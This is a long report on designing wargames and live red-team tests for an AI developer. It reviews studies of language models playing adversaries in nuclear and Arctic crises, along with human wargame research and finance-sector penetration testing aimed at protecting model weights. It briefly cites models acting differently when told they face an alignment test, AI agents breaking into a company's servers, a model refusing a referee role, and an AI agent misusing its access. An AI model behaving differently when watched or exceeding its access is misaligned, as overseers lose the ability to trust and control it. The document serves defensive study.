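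Finally, a person should read each move before the blue players see it. The reviewer needs a written rule about what to correct and should keep the original text, because a reviewer who improves the moves will soon be playing the adversary in place of the model. Someone also has to be ready to take over if the model refuses to play. *Thumb on the scale* (Epstein, 2026) reports a pilot in which one of the models acting as referee refused on safety grounds, and a model asked to plan how to bribe an engineer might do the same.

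### Russia in the Arctic

The National Security Institute, part of George Mason University's law school, tried a more elaborate prompt in November 2025. Fifteen defence attachés and senior officers from twelve NATO countries played the alliance, and a model played Russia. In the scenario, a Russian drilling platform with a naval escort had anchored near Svalbard, in waters where Norway has exclusive economic rights. The NATO players had to decide whether the platform was civilian infrastructure, a business venture or a military move.

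The game had five turns. Both sides made their opening moves at the same time and then reacted to each other, while a gamemaster added new developments. Each turn the attachés had thirty minutes to reach a majority view. If they failed, the alliance did nothing, although individual countries could still act. In the institute's main text the whole crisis lasts about twenty-four hours, but in its appendix each turn lasts that long, so it is hard to judge whether Russia moved at a believable speed.

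The institute prompted the model to weigh the interests of several Russian institutions and then issue a single national decision. Putin's regime had the greatest weight, ahead of the defence and foreign ministries, the domestic security service and the foreign intelligence service. The designers left out military intelligence. A penalty for escalation averaged the risks of NATO retaliation, Chinese disapproval and instability at home. The defence ministry's weight rose by 0.1 if NATO used force, and the foreign ministry's rose by the same amount if diplomatic backlash grew.

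When Norway tried to board the platform, the model sent armed coast guard vessels to block the way and protested to the UN Security Council. It also banned exports of Arctic crude oil, released staged footage that presented the boarding as aggression, and began underwater operations that Russia could deny. The attachés split between those who wanted to press on and those who feared losing the argument in public, a result that would have pleased a human red cell.

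Afterwards the attachés and four outside specialists on Russia assessed the model's play. They found it coherent from turn to turn and recognised the mixture of legal claims, deniable action and pressure short of war. But the specialists thought the model's Russia was too rational. It never threatened to use nuclear weapons, never approached another head of state privately, and never overreacted. Its agencies cooperated without delays, corruption or misleading reports to their superiors.

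Reviewers also complained that the model explained its moves poorly. The prompt asked for a rationale of two or three sentences and a line on each institution's view, but not for the alternatives the model had rejected. The answers mostly described what a move would achieve. At one point Russia proposed a UN conference on the Arctic environment, which didn't seem to serve any particular goal.

Some of the model's moves contained factual errors. It based a "Scientific Safety Zone" on a 1974 convention on safety at sea, and the Latvian attaché pointed out that the convention provides for no such zones. This did little harm, since a real government might make a false legal claim, and answering it gave the attachés something to argue about. The model also offered Poland better terms on liquefied natural gas, which Russia doesn't sell to Poland. No government would make that mistake about its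 own exports. The gamemaster checked only for obvious errors and let it through.

The institute blames much of the caution on its prompt, which penalised escalation and didn't describe Putin's temperament. That is plausible, but one game can't establish it. The institute didn't run the game without the penalty or have a human cell play the same role, so nobody knows how much of the caution came from the prompt rather than the model.

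The model was also old. The institute calls it ChatGPT 4.0, a generation OpenAI introduced in March 2023, and OpenAI had released GPT-5 three months before the game. The reviewers' verdict is therefore useful to people writing such prompts, but it is weak evidence of how a current model would play Russia.

### Why adding 0.1 changes so little

Participants noticed that Russia's pressure rose step by step whatever NATO did. The institute found that the adjustments of 0.1 were too small to produce different behaviour. It doesn't publish the weights or the scoring formula, so the example below uses invented numbers to show how such a rule works.

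Suppose each institution rates each possible action from 0 to 10. An action's score is the sum of these ratings, each multiplied by the institution's weight, minus the average of the three risks, which also run from 0 to 10:

score = Σ (weight × rating) − (NATO risk + China risk + domestic risk) / 3

| Action (all numbers invented) | Regime, weight 0.4 | Defence ministry, 0.2 | Foreign ministry, 0.2 | Intelligence services, 0.2 | Penalty | Score | Score with defence ministry at 0.3 |
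|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block the boarding with armed vessels | 8 | 7 | 5 | 7 | 2 | 5.0 | 5.7 |
| Protest to the UN and wait | 4 | 2 | 9 | 4 | 1 | 3.6 | 3.8 |
| Fire a missile over the platform | 7 | 10 | 1 | 6 | 5 | 1.2 | 2.2 |

If NATO uses force, the defence ministry's weight rises from 0.2 to 0.3. The missile gains most from this but still comes last. Adding 0.1 to an institution's weight changes the gap between two actions by only 0.1 times the difference between that institution's ratings of them. Here the missile gains 0.1 × (10 − 7) = 0.3 points on the armed vessels, but it is 3.8 points behind them. NATO would have to use force thirteen times before Russia fired. Because ratings run from 0 to 10, an adjustment of 0.1 can never close a gap of more than one point, so it can change the first choice only when two actions are almost level.

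The institute recommends larger shifts set off by particular events, such as a jump in risk tolerance after a humiliation. Suppose a humiliation removes the penalty in the example and raises the regime's rating of the missile from 7 to 10. With the original weights, the missile then scores 7.4 and the armed vessels 7.0, so Russia chooses the missile instead. The Office's limit on risk is already a rule of this kind.

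Designers can check a scoring rule before the exercise by listing the likely actions and calculating whether the top-ranked one ever changes. A language model may not do this arithmetic. It processes the weights in a prompt as text, and may treat 0.2 and 0.3 alike. If the ranking matters, an ordinary program should calculate it, and the model can then write up the top-ranked action.

### From early escalation studies to Payne's nuclear crises

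Early studies had raised the opposite worry, that models were too aggressive. Rivera and colleagues (2024) had five models make military and foreign policy decisions for rival nations. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), all of them escalated at first, and most occasionally chose violent or nuclear action, though peaceful actions were more common. Xu and colleagues (2025) found similar results with twelve later models, and better reasoning didn't reduce the risk. Lamparth and colleagues (2024) compared models with national security experts in a crisis between the United States and China. According to Payne's summary, the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, reacted strongly to how the scenario was framed, and could not portray meaningful differences between opponents.

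Hogan and Brennen thought that Snow Globe did better on that last point. They ran a crisis between two fictional countries 20 times for each of three combinations of personas. The crisis ended in armed conflict once with two "doves", four times with a dove and a "hawk", and 14 times with two hawks. The difference between one and four could easily be due to chance, but 14 is clearly higher. But the hawks had been told to pursue their aims even if that meant starting a war. The result shows that the model followed a blunt instruction, which is easier than portraying a particular intelligence service.

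The CIA joined the work on Snow Globe later. *Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System* (Brennan, Grunspan and colleagues, 2025) describes a game that the agency and In-Q-Tel designed and held in April 2025. Six people worked on a geopolitical crisis with AI assistants that had personas such as Pacifist, Aggressor and Tactician. The players rated the experience 4.25 out of 5, but the models were advising them, so this is not evidence about AI adversaries. Earlier testing is more relevant because it found that Mistral 7B, a small model, often drifted towards diplomatic negotiation even when its persona called for something else. The larger GPT-3.5 did so less. Small models appeal to a company like Larkfield because they run on its own computers and keep its plans private. Before using one to play the Office, Larkfield should check that it stays adversarial.

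Payne's tournament used newer models and much longer games. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games totaling 329 turns, and in each turn, each side chose its move without seeing the other's. Some scenarios had a deadline of 12 to 20 turns. Excluding three games in which a model played itself, the results depended heavily on the deadline.

| Model | Won and lost without a deadline | Won and lost with a deadline |
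|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6–0 | 2–4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0–4 | 6–2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1–3 | 3–5 |

GPT-5.2 was restrained in games without a deadline, and its opponents learned that they could pressure it. It used tactical nuclear weapons in every game that had a deadline. Across the tournament, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of games. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession.

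Payne suggests that training gives GPT-5.2 a preference for restraint that a deadline can override. But his rules explain some of the aggression. The side that took the more extreme action gained territory in proportion to the difference, and territory decided most games, so a concession usually meant losing territory. In one of the deadline scenarios, players were also told that only decisive nuclear action could save them. Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the effect of a deadline from the effects of the rest of the scenario.

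Whatever the explanation, deadlines matter to Larkfield because the Office has one. The white cell should check that a model doesn't go well beyond the Office's higher limit on risk in the last round.

### Realism

*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compared six models with American business students who had played the same four crisis simulations. Each group represented a country or organisation and chose one economic, one security and one political action per round. The models picked the same action as the students 25 to 54 per cent of the time in the first round and 16 to 33 per cent in the second.

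Each choice had three to six options, so picking at random would match the students 17 to 33 per cent of the time. By the second round, the models agreed with the students about as often as random picks would. The students weren't experts, and another group of students might also have disagreed with them, so the low agreement doesn't necessarily mean the models played badly. But it suggests that a believable first move is poor evidence about the rest of the game.

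The models mostly explained their choices in terms of stability, coordination and reducing risk, with little adversarial reasoning. One of the six, GPT-5.2, used nuclear weapons in every deadline game in Payne's study. The two studies differed in their prompts, menus and rules, so it makes little sense to call a model peaceful or warlike in general. Designers have to test a model in the role and under the rules they mean to use.

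Human adversary cells are an imperfect standard too. Sullivan suspected that his own team was better than the enemy it played. But a company can ask a former intelligence officer which services he has dealt with and when, and discount his advice accordingly. It can't do this with a model that learned about Sorvia's officers from an unknown mixture of news reports, memoirs and spy novels.

There is even less evidence on exercises against AI developers. All of these games concern disasters or crises between states, and none has a model playing a gang or an intelligence service that wants to steal model weights. They also don't show how well a model would play a misaligned AI, a role that people have usually played.

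### Variation between runs

Two groups of people would also play the Office differently, but few companies can afford to repeat an exercise often enough to measure the variation unless a model plays the role. Snow Globe's two hawks went to war in 14 of 20 runs, so an organiser who ran the game once and saw peace would have had the less likely result. Even 20 runs leave a wide margin of error. The standard error of a proportion *p* over *n* runs is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), here √(0.7 × 0.3/20) ≈ 0.10, so the true rate of war could plausibly be from 50 to 90 per cent. A hundred runs with the same proportion would narrow this to about 60 to 80 per cent.

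Payne spread his 21 games over seven scenarios and six pairings, so he could hardly repeat the same conditions. Some of the differences he attributes to the models' characters may be due to chance.

Larkfield's managers can't play a hundred times, but before the exercise the white cell could write down one plausible set of their decisions and have the model reply to it a hundred times. If the Office approaches the engineer in ninety replies and the supplier in ten, the white cell can prepare for the approach to the engineer, knowing that the other is still possible.

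A model that also acts as referee adds more variation. Epstein took 378 player actions from nine games about the July 2026 incident in which AI agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He kept the dice rolls fixed and had models rule on the actions twice. When a model could only adjust a target number taken from a rulebook, 3 to 6 per cent of the outcomes changed between runs. When it set the target itself, 14 to 16 per cent changed. The players followed a script, so these figures don't measure AI adversaries, and the work has not yet passed peer review. The results do suggest that fixed numbers make a model's rulings more consistent, though not necessarily more accurate. The numerical limits in the Office's profile may help in the same way.

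### Sensitivity to wording

Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 recent models to rate from 0 to 100 how willing they were to start a war. He varied five facts, including the chance of success and the number of civilian victims. In half the trials, he added a sentence telling the model that this was a test of its alignment with human values. With that sentence, the average rating fell from 20.7 to 7.3. Every model's average fell, and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's went from 27 to almost zero. The chance of success had the largest effect on 17 of the 20 models without the added sentence, but when it was included, the number of civilian victims had the largest effect on 12.

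These were single ratings, not moves in a game, and the added sentence was unusually direct. But organisers may write something similar without thinking. A prompt that begins by saying an AI company is running a safety exercise may produce a gentler Office than one that begins with the profile. Larkfield should try both openings, along with a few rewordings of the profile that keep its meaning. If the Office's first move depends on the version, the white cell should choose the wording before play and keep every version with the results.

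A briefing can also steer a human red cell, but a former intelligence officer who reads that the scenario is only an exercise will still play a spy.

### Whether stated reasons match choices

Larkfield's managers rely on the adversary to explain its moves. A model playing the adversary can always give an explanation, but it may not be the real reason for the move.

Payne had his models write an assessment and a forecast, then gave both back to them when they chose an action. He found some signs that this reasoning affected their choices. Claude, for instance, described a limit short of all-out nuclear war and never went past it. But GPT-5.2, when it had no deadline, accurately described how its restraint was losing the game and then continued to show restraint. Putting the reasoning first also doesn't prove that it caused the choice. Payne also required a statement reconciling the forecast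 with the action, but the model wrote it in the same reply as the action, so it may be a justification after the fact.

Checking a model's stated reasons against its choices requires exact records. In Payne's main text, GPT-5.2 twice chose a lesser nuclear step, and each time a simulated accident turned it into all-out war. The model's rationale for one of those choices described strikes "strictly limited to military targets". Some footnotes, however, record all-out war as the model's own choice. The rationale roughly fits the choice described in the main text but flatly contradicts the one recorded in those footnotes.

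A better test uses Chupilkin's method and changes the facts. Suppose the model playing the Office writes that it is pausing because of Larkfield's audit. The white cell can return to the start of the round and ask the model again, twenty times with the audit in the history and twenty times with it deleted. If the Office pauses about as often either way, the audit probably wasn't the reason, and the managers shouldn't credit the audit for the pause. Nobody can run this test on a human red cell, because people can't forget the audit.

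Until a model has passed such checks in the Office's role, Larkfield would do better to keep a human red leader and use the model as the leader's staff. Each round, the model could draft five moves, and the leader would choose one, correct the facts and write down why. This would still save four people's time, and the managers would have someone to question after the game.

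## How an adversary's moves change what players decide

Whether a person, a script or a language model plays the Office, Larkfield's managers see only a log entry, an email or a line of news. The exercise is useful only if what they see leads them to decide something. The same theft can lead to quite different decisions depending on when the managers hear of it, whom they suspect and what they think the organisers expect.

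### Five routes from a move to a decision

Time pressure removes options. Suppose the managers learn that someone is copying the weights and will finish in forty minutes. The outside investigators they would normally call need two hours, so the managers must either disconnect customers on weak evidence or let the copying finish. Designers should keep this deadline separate from the exercise's own schedule, so that the managers hurry because of what the Office does and not just because lunch is near.

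Uncertainty about who acted matters when each suspect calls for a different response, as in RAND's Robot Insurgency. Suppose an email from Larkfield's head of research tells the storage team to give a contractor access tonight. Questioning it delays her by a few hours if she wrote it, but if an intruder wrote it from her account, a reply asking her to confirm goes to the intruder. A player will probably suggest walking to her office, so the white cell should know whether she is in the building.

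A move can also divide a team that agrees on all the facts. Once the engineer in debt has confessed, Larkfield's head of security may want him to keep meeting the Office's people so the company can give them a false file, while its lawyer may want him out of the building that day. In the Arctic wargame, the model's Russia split the NATO players in a similar way. A company's designers should find out beforehand who decides when managers disagree, unless the exercise is meant to reveal that.

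Some moves matter because they cross a threshold. Larkfield's emergency plan might require the chief executive to call the government once any part of the weights has left the company. The managers spend a day debating whether some odd log entries justify a call, and then network staff report that 2 per cent of the file has gone. That fragment is useless to the Office, but the plan now requires the chief executive to call.

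Players also act on what they believe the organisers want. Managers in an exercise about theft expect a theft, so they may suspend an engineer over one blocked file transfer when in their normal work they would accept his explanation. The white cell can weaken this expectation by giving the exercise a neutral title and including some ordinary news in the scenario. It can also ask the managers afterwards what they thought it was looking for.

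A single inject often affects players' decisions in several of these ways at once. If the managers panic, the organisers can't tell what caused it unless they have changed one thing and kept the rest the same.

### A threat and a weapon

*Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) reports on the International Crisis Wargame, an experiment with 580 players in 115 games. Just over half the players had at least fifteen years of professional experience. Each team of four to six acted as the cabinet of a nuclear-armed country, Our State. An equally strong neighbour, Other State, had stirred up an uprising in a disputed region and claimed to rule the region.

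The researchers told some teams, chosen at random, that they could hack the system Other State used to control its nuclear weapons. They told others that Other State could do this to them, some both, and some neither. They described the two attacks in nearly the same words, saying that each would probably work but that nobody knew for how long.

Everything else stayed the same, including the adversary. Each team wrote a plan for the opening crisis and then another for a worse one, in which Other State invaded and mobilised its nuclear forces. The second crisis was the same whatever a team planned for the first, so Other State followed a single fixed script.

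| What the team had | Nuclear alert, first crisis | Used the hack, first crisis | Used the hack, second crisis | Used nuclear weapons, second crisis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A hack only | 41% | 45% | 82% | 21% |
| A hack and a threat | 38% | About half as often | 92% | 11% |
| A threat only | 28% | None to use | None to use | 0% |
| Neither | 28% | None to use | None to use | 0% |

In the games, teams that faced only the threat of losing control of their nuclear weapons tended to hold back, and 60 per cent of their players said after the first crisis that the threat had made them more cautious about nuclear weapons. One theory had held that this threat would be the dangerous part, because a government that fears losing control of its weapons may fire first. Some teams did respond to the threat by letting junior commanders or automatic systems launch without further orders.

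The hack made teams bolder. Nine teams with a hack used nuclear weapons, while no team without one did, and chance is a poor explanation for that difference. Chance could easily explain the gap between 21 and 11 per cent, because with about 29 teams in each group, those figures represent only about six teams and three teams.

In the second crisis, a little over 30 per cent of the teams without a hack wrote one into their plans anyway. Schneider and colleagues think this is because players were overconfident about hacking. But the organisers had given every team a sheet about hacking Other State's nuclear controls, even if only to tell them they had no access. Some teams may have added a hack because they could see from the sheet that the organisers were interested in hacking. The results can't separate this explanation from overconfidence.

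The two crises also seem to show how teams respond when an adversary crosses a threshold. From the first crisis to the second, the share of teams on nuclear alert rose from 33 to 81 per cent, and the share using nuclear weapons rose from none to 9 per cent. This evidence is weaker than the comparison between groups, because the worse crisis always came second, after players had practised, and because Other State had done several alarming things at once.

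The researchers deliberately made the hack more powerful than a real one would probably be. The later paper *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* argues that a network's structure determines whether such attacks are feasible and effective, so a developer's version should state which systems the intruder can reach.

Larkfield could borrow the design. The white cell could tell half the teams that they can disable any stolen copy of the model, then see whether those teams wait longer than the others before disconnecting the servers. In another exercise, it could tell half the teams that the Office can cut communications with the data centre. If those teams let the night shift or a program shut down the model without asking anyone, the directors will want to decide before an emergency whether they approve of that.

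### Opponents who react

In *Evidence of the unthinkable*, Reddie and Goldblum (2023) used live opponents. Their online game, SIGNAL, puts three players in charge of invented countries, two of which have nuclear weapons. Over five rounds, players compete for resources and buildings and try not to lose territory. They can bluff, form alliances and retaliate.

In 209 games, the nuclear players had only high-yield weapons. In another 216, they also had low-yield weapons and weapons that disable infrastructure with an electromagnetic pulse. The map, rules and scoring stayed the same. The odds of nuclear use were 2 per cent higher with the extra weapons, but the margin of error ran from about a third lower to half higher.

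The same researchers surveyed 208 people about similar crises. Respondents read a fixed text describing an adversary's planned military base, then a cyberattack of unknown origin and a nuclear threat, and advised their leader. In this survey, the extra weapons multiplied the odds of recommending nuclear use by either 3.1 or 3.7 (the article gives conflicting figures).

The extra weapons had a large effect with a written adversary but almost none with live ones. The live opponents may have caused this, but the survey differed in other ways. Respondents could recommend as many actions as they liked without giving anything up, and those with the extra weapons had more nuclear options to choose from. When Reddie and Goldblum counted only first choices, the effect was smaller and could have been due to chance. In a scripted tabletop exercise, Larkfield's managers could also recommend every action,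 so the white cell should make them rank their choices or pay for them from a budget.

None of the studies described here compares a scripted adversary with a free-playing one by giving similar groups the same crisis. Larkfield could do so with pairs of teams. A red cell would play freely against one team, and the white cell would then repeat the same moves, at the same times, against the other team as a script. Both teams would face the same attacks, but only the first could influence them. Some moves would make no sense to the second team, for instance if it had already closed the account the Office was using. The white cell should record such cases instead of changing the script to fit.

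A game with live opponents also requires other players to be available at the same time. The reviewer in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Video game review* (2019) tried to play SIGNAL but found nobody else online, and the scheduled sessions were during working hours.

SIGNAL's players knew when the game would end, so they could attack in the last round without fear of retaliation. The published coefficients imply that somebody used nuclear weapons in about 73 per cent of games. Without the last round, the figure is 61 per cent for games with only high-yield weapons and 66 per cent for the others. Some of that drop is inevitable, because excluding any round excludes its attacks. Larkfield can reduce the problem by stopping one round early without warning.

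### Do role-players decide as the real parties did?

When New Zealand split up its state electricity generator in 1999, executives at a competitor, Contact Energy, role-played the managers of the new companies. They ignored the results because the behaviour in the role-play was so different from what they expected of the market. One of the executives later told Kesten Green, a forecasting researcher, that the exercise "had already foretold the future". This is one manager's recollection, but Green went on to test whether role-playing could predict behaviour.

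In Green's role-plays (*Forecasting decisions in conflict situations*, 2002), each student read a description of one role, with instructions to take it seriously and stay in character. The students then read about the conflict, met as the opposing parties, and improvised until they reached a decision or ran out of time. Afterward, they matched their decision to one on a list. Five students at a time played a nurses' pay dispute, for example, and if the two sides hadn't agreed after thirty minutes, they had to accept a mediator.

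*Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts* (Green, 2005) combines the results for eight real conflicts whose names and details Green had mostly disguised. He kept the descriptions, roles and lists the same and varied the forecasting method. Other students read the same material and predicted the decision alone, as did experts in game theory, the mathematics of strategic choice.

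| Conflict | Random choice | Students' judgement | Game theorists | Student role-players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch artists and their government, over financial support | 17% | 5% | 6% | 29% |
| American football players and team owners, over revenue | 25% | 13% | 29% | 60% |
| An appliance maker's plan to sell through supermarkets | 33% | 15% | 23% | 75% |
| A takeover bid for a telephone company | 25% | 29% | 0% | 40% |
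| Steel company managers, over investment in new plants | 33% | 35% | 22% | 59% |
| An employee and her employer, over a pay grade | 25% | 35% | 43% | 60% |
| Iraq and Syria, over the Euphrates in 1975 | 33% | 51% | 75% | 90% |
| Nurses and management, over pay | 33% | 64% | 50% | 82% |
| Average | 28% | 31% | 31% | 62% |

The averages cover 354 judgements by students, 101 forecasts by 23 game theorists, and 105 role-plays. Role-players did best in every conflict. Before seeing any results, 77 people interested in conflict expected game theorists to be right half the time and role-players 40 per cent of the time.

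The fairest comparison is between the two groups of students, since the game theorists were unpaid volunteers and apparently built no formal models. But even there, each role-play used several people, sometimes for an hour or more, while each judgement usually came from one person. Pooling the judgements wouldn't have closed the gap in the first three conflicts, where the students making them did worse than chance. *Forecasting Decisions in Conflicts*, Green's thesis, reports more success with a less demanding method, in which forecasters systematically compared each conflict with similar ones and were right 45 per cent of the time.

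Acting out the roles seems to matter. In *Role Thinking*, Green and Armstrong (2011) asked people to imagine how each party would see a conflict, without acting it out. The study covered nine conflicts and included forecasts from 27 students at a naval postgraduate school, classed as experts, and 103 second-year students. Imagining the roles didn't make the forecasts more accurate, while groups that acted out the same conflicts were right 60 per cent of the time. This should worry anyone who scripts an adversary, because they have to imagine the Office's decisions in much the same way. Before writing the engineer's part, Larkfield's designers could have two people briefly play the Office and its engineer.

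Armstrong (2001), in *Role Playing*, advises choosing players somewhat similar to the people they represent. That is sensible, but matching players to roles made little difference in Green's steel company role-plays. In eight groups, he gave the chairman's role to "natural leaders" and the financial roles to students good with figures. Five of those groups reached the decision made in real life, as did five of the nine groups with random casting. Seventeen groups are too few to settle the matter, and the role-plays did not test whether casting matters for a role such as a foreign intelligence officer.

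Eight conflicts are also a small sample, and nearly all of this evidence comes from Green and Armstrong. For six of the eight, the lists of possible decisions were written after the conflicts had ended. For three conflicts, most of the five people who later rated the options thought none fully matched what had happened. More than a third of individual role-plays were wrong. The most common result was right in seven of the eight conflicts, but Green had at least ten role-plays of each, while Larkfield's directors may see only one.

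### Officials who held back

Green's players were mostly students. *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?* (Pauly, 2018) uses declassified records of Cold War wargames in which senior American officials took part. The players declined to launch nuclear attacks partly because they feared retaliation, but also because they worried about their reputations or thought conventional weapons would work better.

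*The Elite Taboo Against Using Nuclear Weapons*, the Belfer Center's announcement of a talk by Pauly, explains why he studied officials. Recent research had cast doubt on whether the American public objects to using nuclear weapons, but the public doesn't make that decision. Pauly looked at what officials chose in different scenarios and how they explained their choices.

Pauly studied existing records and could not assign officials to scenarios or hold anything constant. Two games that ended differently may also have had different players, crises and rulings from the organisers. The records are therefore better evidence of which reasons officials found persuasive in front of colleagues than of why games ended differently.

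Those reasons may come from outside the story. An official may worry that allies would turn against the United States, or that the people in the room would remember him as the man who started a nuclear war. The rules could also encourage restraint. Reddie and Goldblum note that some traditional wargames end as soon as someone uses a nuclear weapon, so a player who wants to keep playing has a reason not to use one.

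Ludvik (2019) observes in *Article Review 120* that the historical answer to Pauly's question has been an almost unqualified no. The officials' restraint in the games is consistent with that record, but this is weak evidence that the games predict real decisions, because someone who predicted restraint in every crisis since 1945 without running any games would also have been right.

A developer faces the same problem when senior managers play in front of their directors. If all the managers refuse to pay a ransom, they may mean it, or nobody may want to be the first to suggest paying. The white cell can ask for private written votes before the discussion. If four of seven managers vote to pay and the group then refuses unanimously, the directors learn something about how the group makes decisions.

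### When nothing real is at stake

Disconnecting customers in an exercise loses no revenue and launching a missile kills nobody, so play may tell the directors little about what the same people would do in an emergency. Some players take risks to see what happens, while others play safe to impress their colleagues, so it isn't clear whether players are more or less cautious than they would be in a real crisis. Players used nuclear weapons in about 73 per cent of SIGNAL games but in only 9 per cent of the second crises in the International Crisis Wargame. The scoring, players and scenarios all differed, and neither figure is an estimate of how often a real government would use them.

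Defenders of wargames reply that players become absorbed. Schneider and colleagues cite the strategist Thomas Schelling, who recalled players coming to see a game as "either real or as one that could be real". His account may be true of long games with committed players, but it is an organiser's impression, and absorbed players still know they will go home afterwards.

A better reply is that if the lack of real stakes makes every team bolder by the same amount, the difference between teams with a hack and teams without one will still be roughly right. But stakes may affect the two groups differently. A real president would presumably ask hard questions before relying on an untested hack to stop a nuclear attack, whereas a player can just accept the information sheet. In that case the game exaggerates how much the hack changes decisions, so the direction of the effect is more believable than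 its size.

Green's results are the strongest reply, because he compared play with what really happened. His students had nothing at stake in the Euphrates dispute, but nine of ten groups reached the same decision as the real governments. Play can therefore reproduce some real decisions even when players face no real consequences. None of the eight conflicts resembled a theft from an AI developer, though, so the results don't show that play would do the same there.

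How much the objection matters depends on what Larkfield wants to conclude. If nobody in the room knows who may disconnect the servers, that finding stands, because real fear would not have given them the answer. If a team finds a way to check a suspicious email without alerting the intruder, the idea would be just as good in an emergency. The directors can place some trust in a difference between teams that received different injects, especially if it is large and appears again with other managers. They should put little weight on the managers' statements that they would shut down their best product or refuse to pay, because fear and money would affect those decisions most.

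Larkfield could also run Green's test itself. The white cell would take a real break-in at another company, disguise the names and have several teams play it, with colleagues acting as the intruders. It would leave out anyone who recognised the case. If the real company waited nine days to tell its customers and every Larkfield team told them on the first afternoon, Larkfield's managers might be more honest, but the directors should also consider that telling imaginary customers has no real consequences.

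## Live red-team exercises against AI developers

Larkfield's white cell gave the Office a 0.4 chance of moving a stolen file out of the company. Two advisers reached that figure by debate, without testing any computer systems. In a live red-team exercise, hired testers would try to get a file past the company's real defences.

Financial regulators have published detailed rules for live red-team exercises, which they call threat-led penetration tests because the testers choose what to try based on intelligence about actual attackers. An AI developer can copy most of the procedure, but it has to find a substitute for the regulator who supervises a bank's test.

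### The rules in finance

British regulators have tested firms under a framework called CBEST since 2014, and the Bank of England's *CBEST Threat Intelligence-Led Assessments* (2024) guides participating firms through each stage. The European Central Bank (ECB) published the current edition of the EU counterpart, TIBER-EU, in 2025. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires selected financial firms to undergo such a test at least every three years, according to the legal news site Regulation Tomorrow. Detailed rules followed in 2025 and are available on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database. An ECB guide of November 2025 notes that only DORA and its detailed rules are legally binding, but TIBER-EU matches them closely.

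| Stage | What happens | Time allowed in the EU |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | The firm forms a small team to run the test, sets the scope and hires outsiders | Up to six months |
| Threat intelligence | Specialists study likely attackers and propose scenarios | About four to six weeks |
| Test plan | The testers turn the scenarios into planned attacks | About two to three weeks |
| Active testing | The testers attack in secret | At least twelve weeks |
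| Reports and replay | Testers and defenders compare what each side did | Within ten weeks of the end of testing |
| Summary and repairs | The firm reports its findings and plans its repairs | Within eight weeks of the authority's assessment of both sides' reports |

A bank that used all the time allowed and tested for the minimum twelve weeks would need 62 to 65 weeks, plus the time the authority took to assess the reports. CBEST has no fixed minimum, but the Bank of England suggests about fourteen weeks for the testing stage and nine to twelve months for an average project. It tells firms to allow longer if the scope needs it.

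The EU chose twelve weeks, based on experience with TIBER-EU, to give testers time to get in, move around and reach their targets. Larkfield needs at least as long. Copying a terabyte at one megabyte per second takes nearly twelve days, so a one-week test would exclude a thief who copies that much data that slowly. Even twelve weeks is short compared with the year the Office has.

### The people who know

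A small control team inside the firm runs the test and performs many of the functions of a white cell. The blue players are everyone else who defends the firm's systems, including suppliers' staff. They learn of the test only when the attack is over. CBEST's guide usually allows one expert per tested system to know about the test. The firm uses a code name for the project because a calendar entry called "red team" would reveal it.

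Control team members should be at the top of the chain through which staff report a break-in. If a night-shift analyst notices and reports the testers, the report reaches someone who can stop it before the company calls the police or warns its customers. Larkfield's control team might consist of the operations director, the head of security, a lawyer and the engineer in charge of the storage system. The directors would approve the scope and hear about progress.

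Most of the people with the authority to disconnect Larkfield's customers know about the test, so it reveals very little about how they would decide. A live test can show whether the analyst raises the alarm and how quickly it reaches the operations director, but Larkfield still needs a tabletop exercise to find out what the director would do next.

In finance, a test manager from the authority also watches the control team. The manager can refuse to recognise a test if someone leaks it or cheats. Under CBEST, testers must tell the regulator if they suspect a firm has manipulated the process to get a better result, for example by leaving a vulnerable system out of scope. No one at Larkfield has the test manager's role. The directors could give it to an outside reviewer who sees the whole plan, can object to exclusions and reports to them rather than to the head of security.

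### Choosing the attackers

An outside intelligence provider studies who might attack the firm and what those attackers could learn about it, including passwords for sale and careless posts by employees. The EU rules separate these specialists from the testers, even if both work for the same company. The provider proposes scenarios, and the leader of the control team picks at least three. One may be what TIBER-EU calls a "scenario-X", which involves a threat that nobody has yet seen.

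Under TIBER-EU, the scenarios should also cover loss of secrecy, corruption of data and interruption of service. For Larkfield, the Office could try to steal the weights, a rival's hired intruders could tamper with training data, and a criminal gang could try to take the model offline. RAND's attacker levels can determine how much money and how many staff the testers pretend to have. A scenario-X could start with one of Larkfield's own AI agents misusing the access it needs for its work.

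The testers must be experienced because they will work on systems customers depend on. For outside testers, the EU rules normally require a manager with at least five years' experience, two colleagues with at least two each, five references and insurance against misconduct. Larkfield's own engineers would know the defences too well, as they would in a red cell. The ECB allows internal testers only in exceptional cases and recommends that an experienced outside test manager join them.

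### Flags that prove access

A flag is an agreed objective that shows the testers have reached a system. In a bank, it might be access to the system that approves payments. A developer should choose flags that prove access without putting anything valuable at risk.

| Target at Larkfield | Flag | What the testers leave alone |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Open a marker file stored beside the weights, then move a stand-in file of random numbers to an outside server that Larkfield controls | The real weights |
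| Training systems | Change one agreed setting in a dummy training job | Real training data and jobs in progress |
| Research methods | Retrieve an invented research note from a restricted folder | Real notes and unpublished results |
| Supplier | Reach a marked machine at Larkfield from a supplier's maintenance account | The supplier's other customers |
| Insider | Start with an ordinary engineer's access and open a marker file that the job doesn't require | Colleagues' private messages |

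The stand-in should be as large as the real weights and have the same permissions and alarms. If the engineer in charge of storage puts it in a folder that is easier to reach than the real weights, the test measures the security of that folder. The testers should also send the stand-in to a server that Larkfield controls, so that nobody has to rely on their promise to delete it.

Two flags for the weights are more informative than one. Suppose the testers open the marker file but can't get the stand-in out. Larkfield then knows that an intruder could read or perhaps damage files beside the weights, but that its limits on outgoing data worked. With a single flag called "steal the weights", the exercise would have recorded only that the testers failed, and Larkfield could have missed that they had reached those files.

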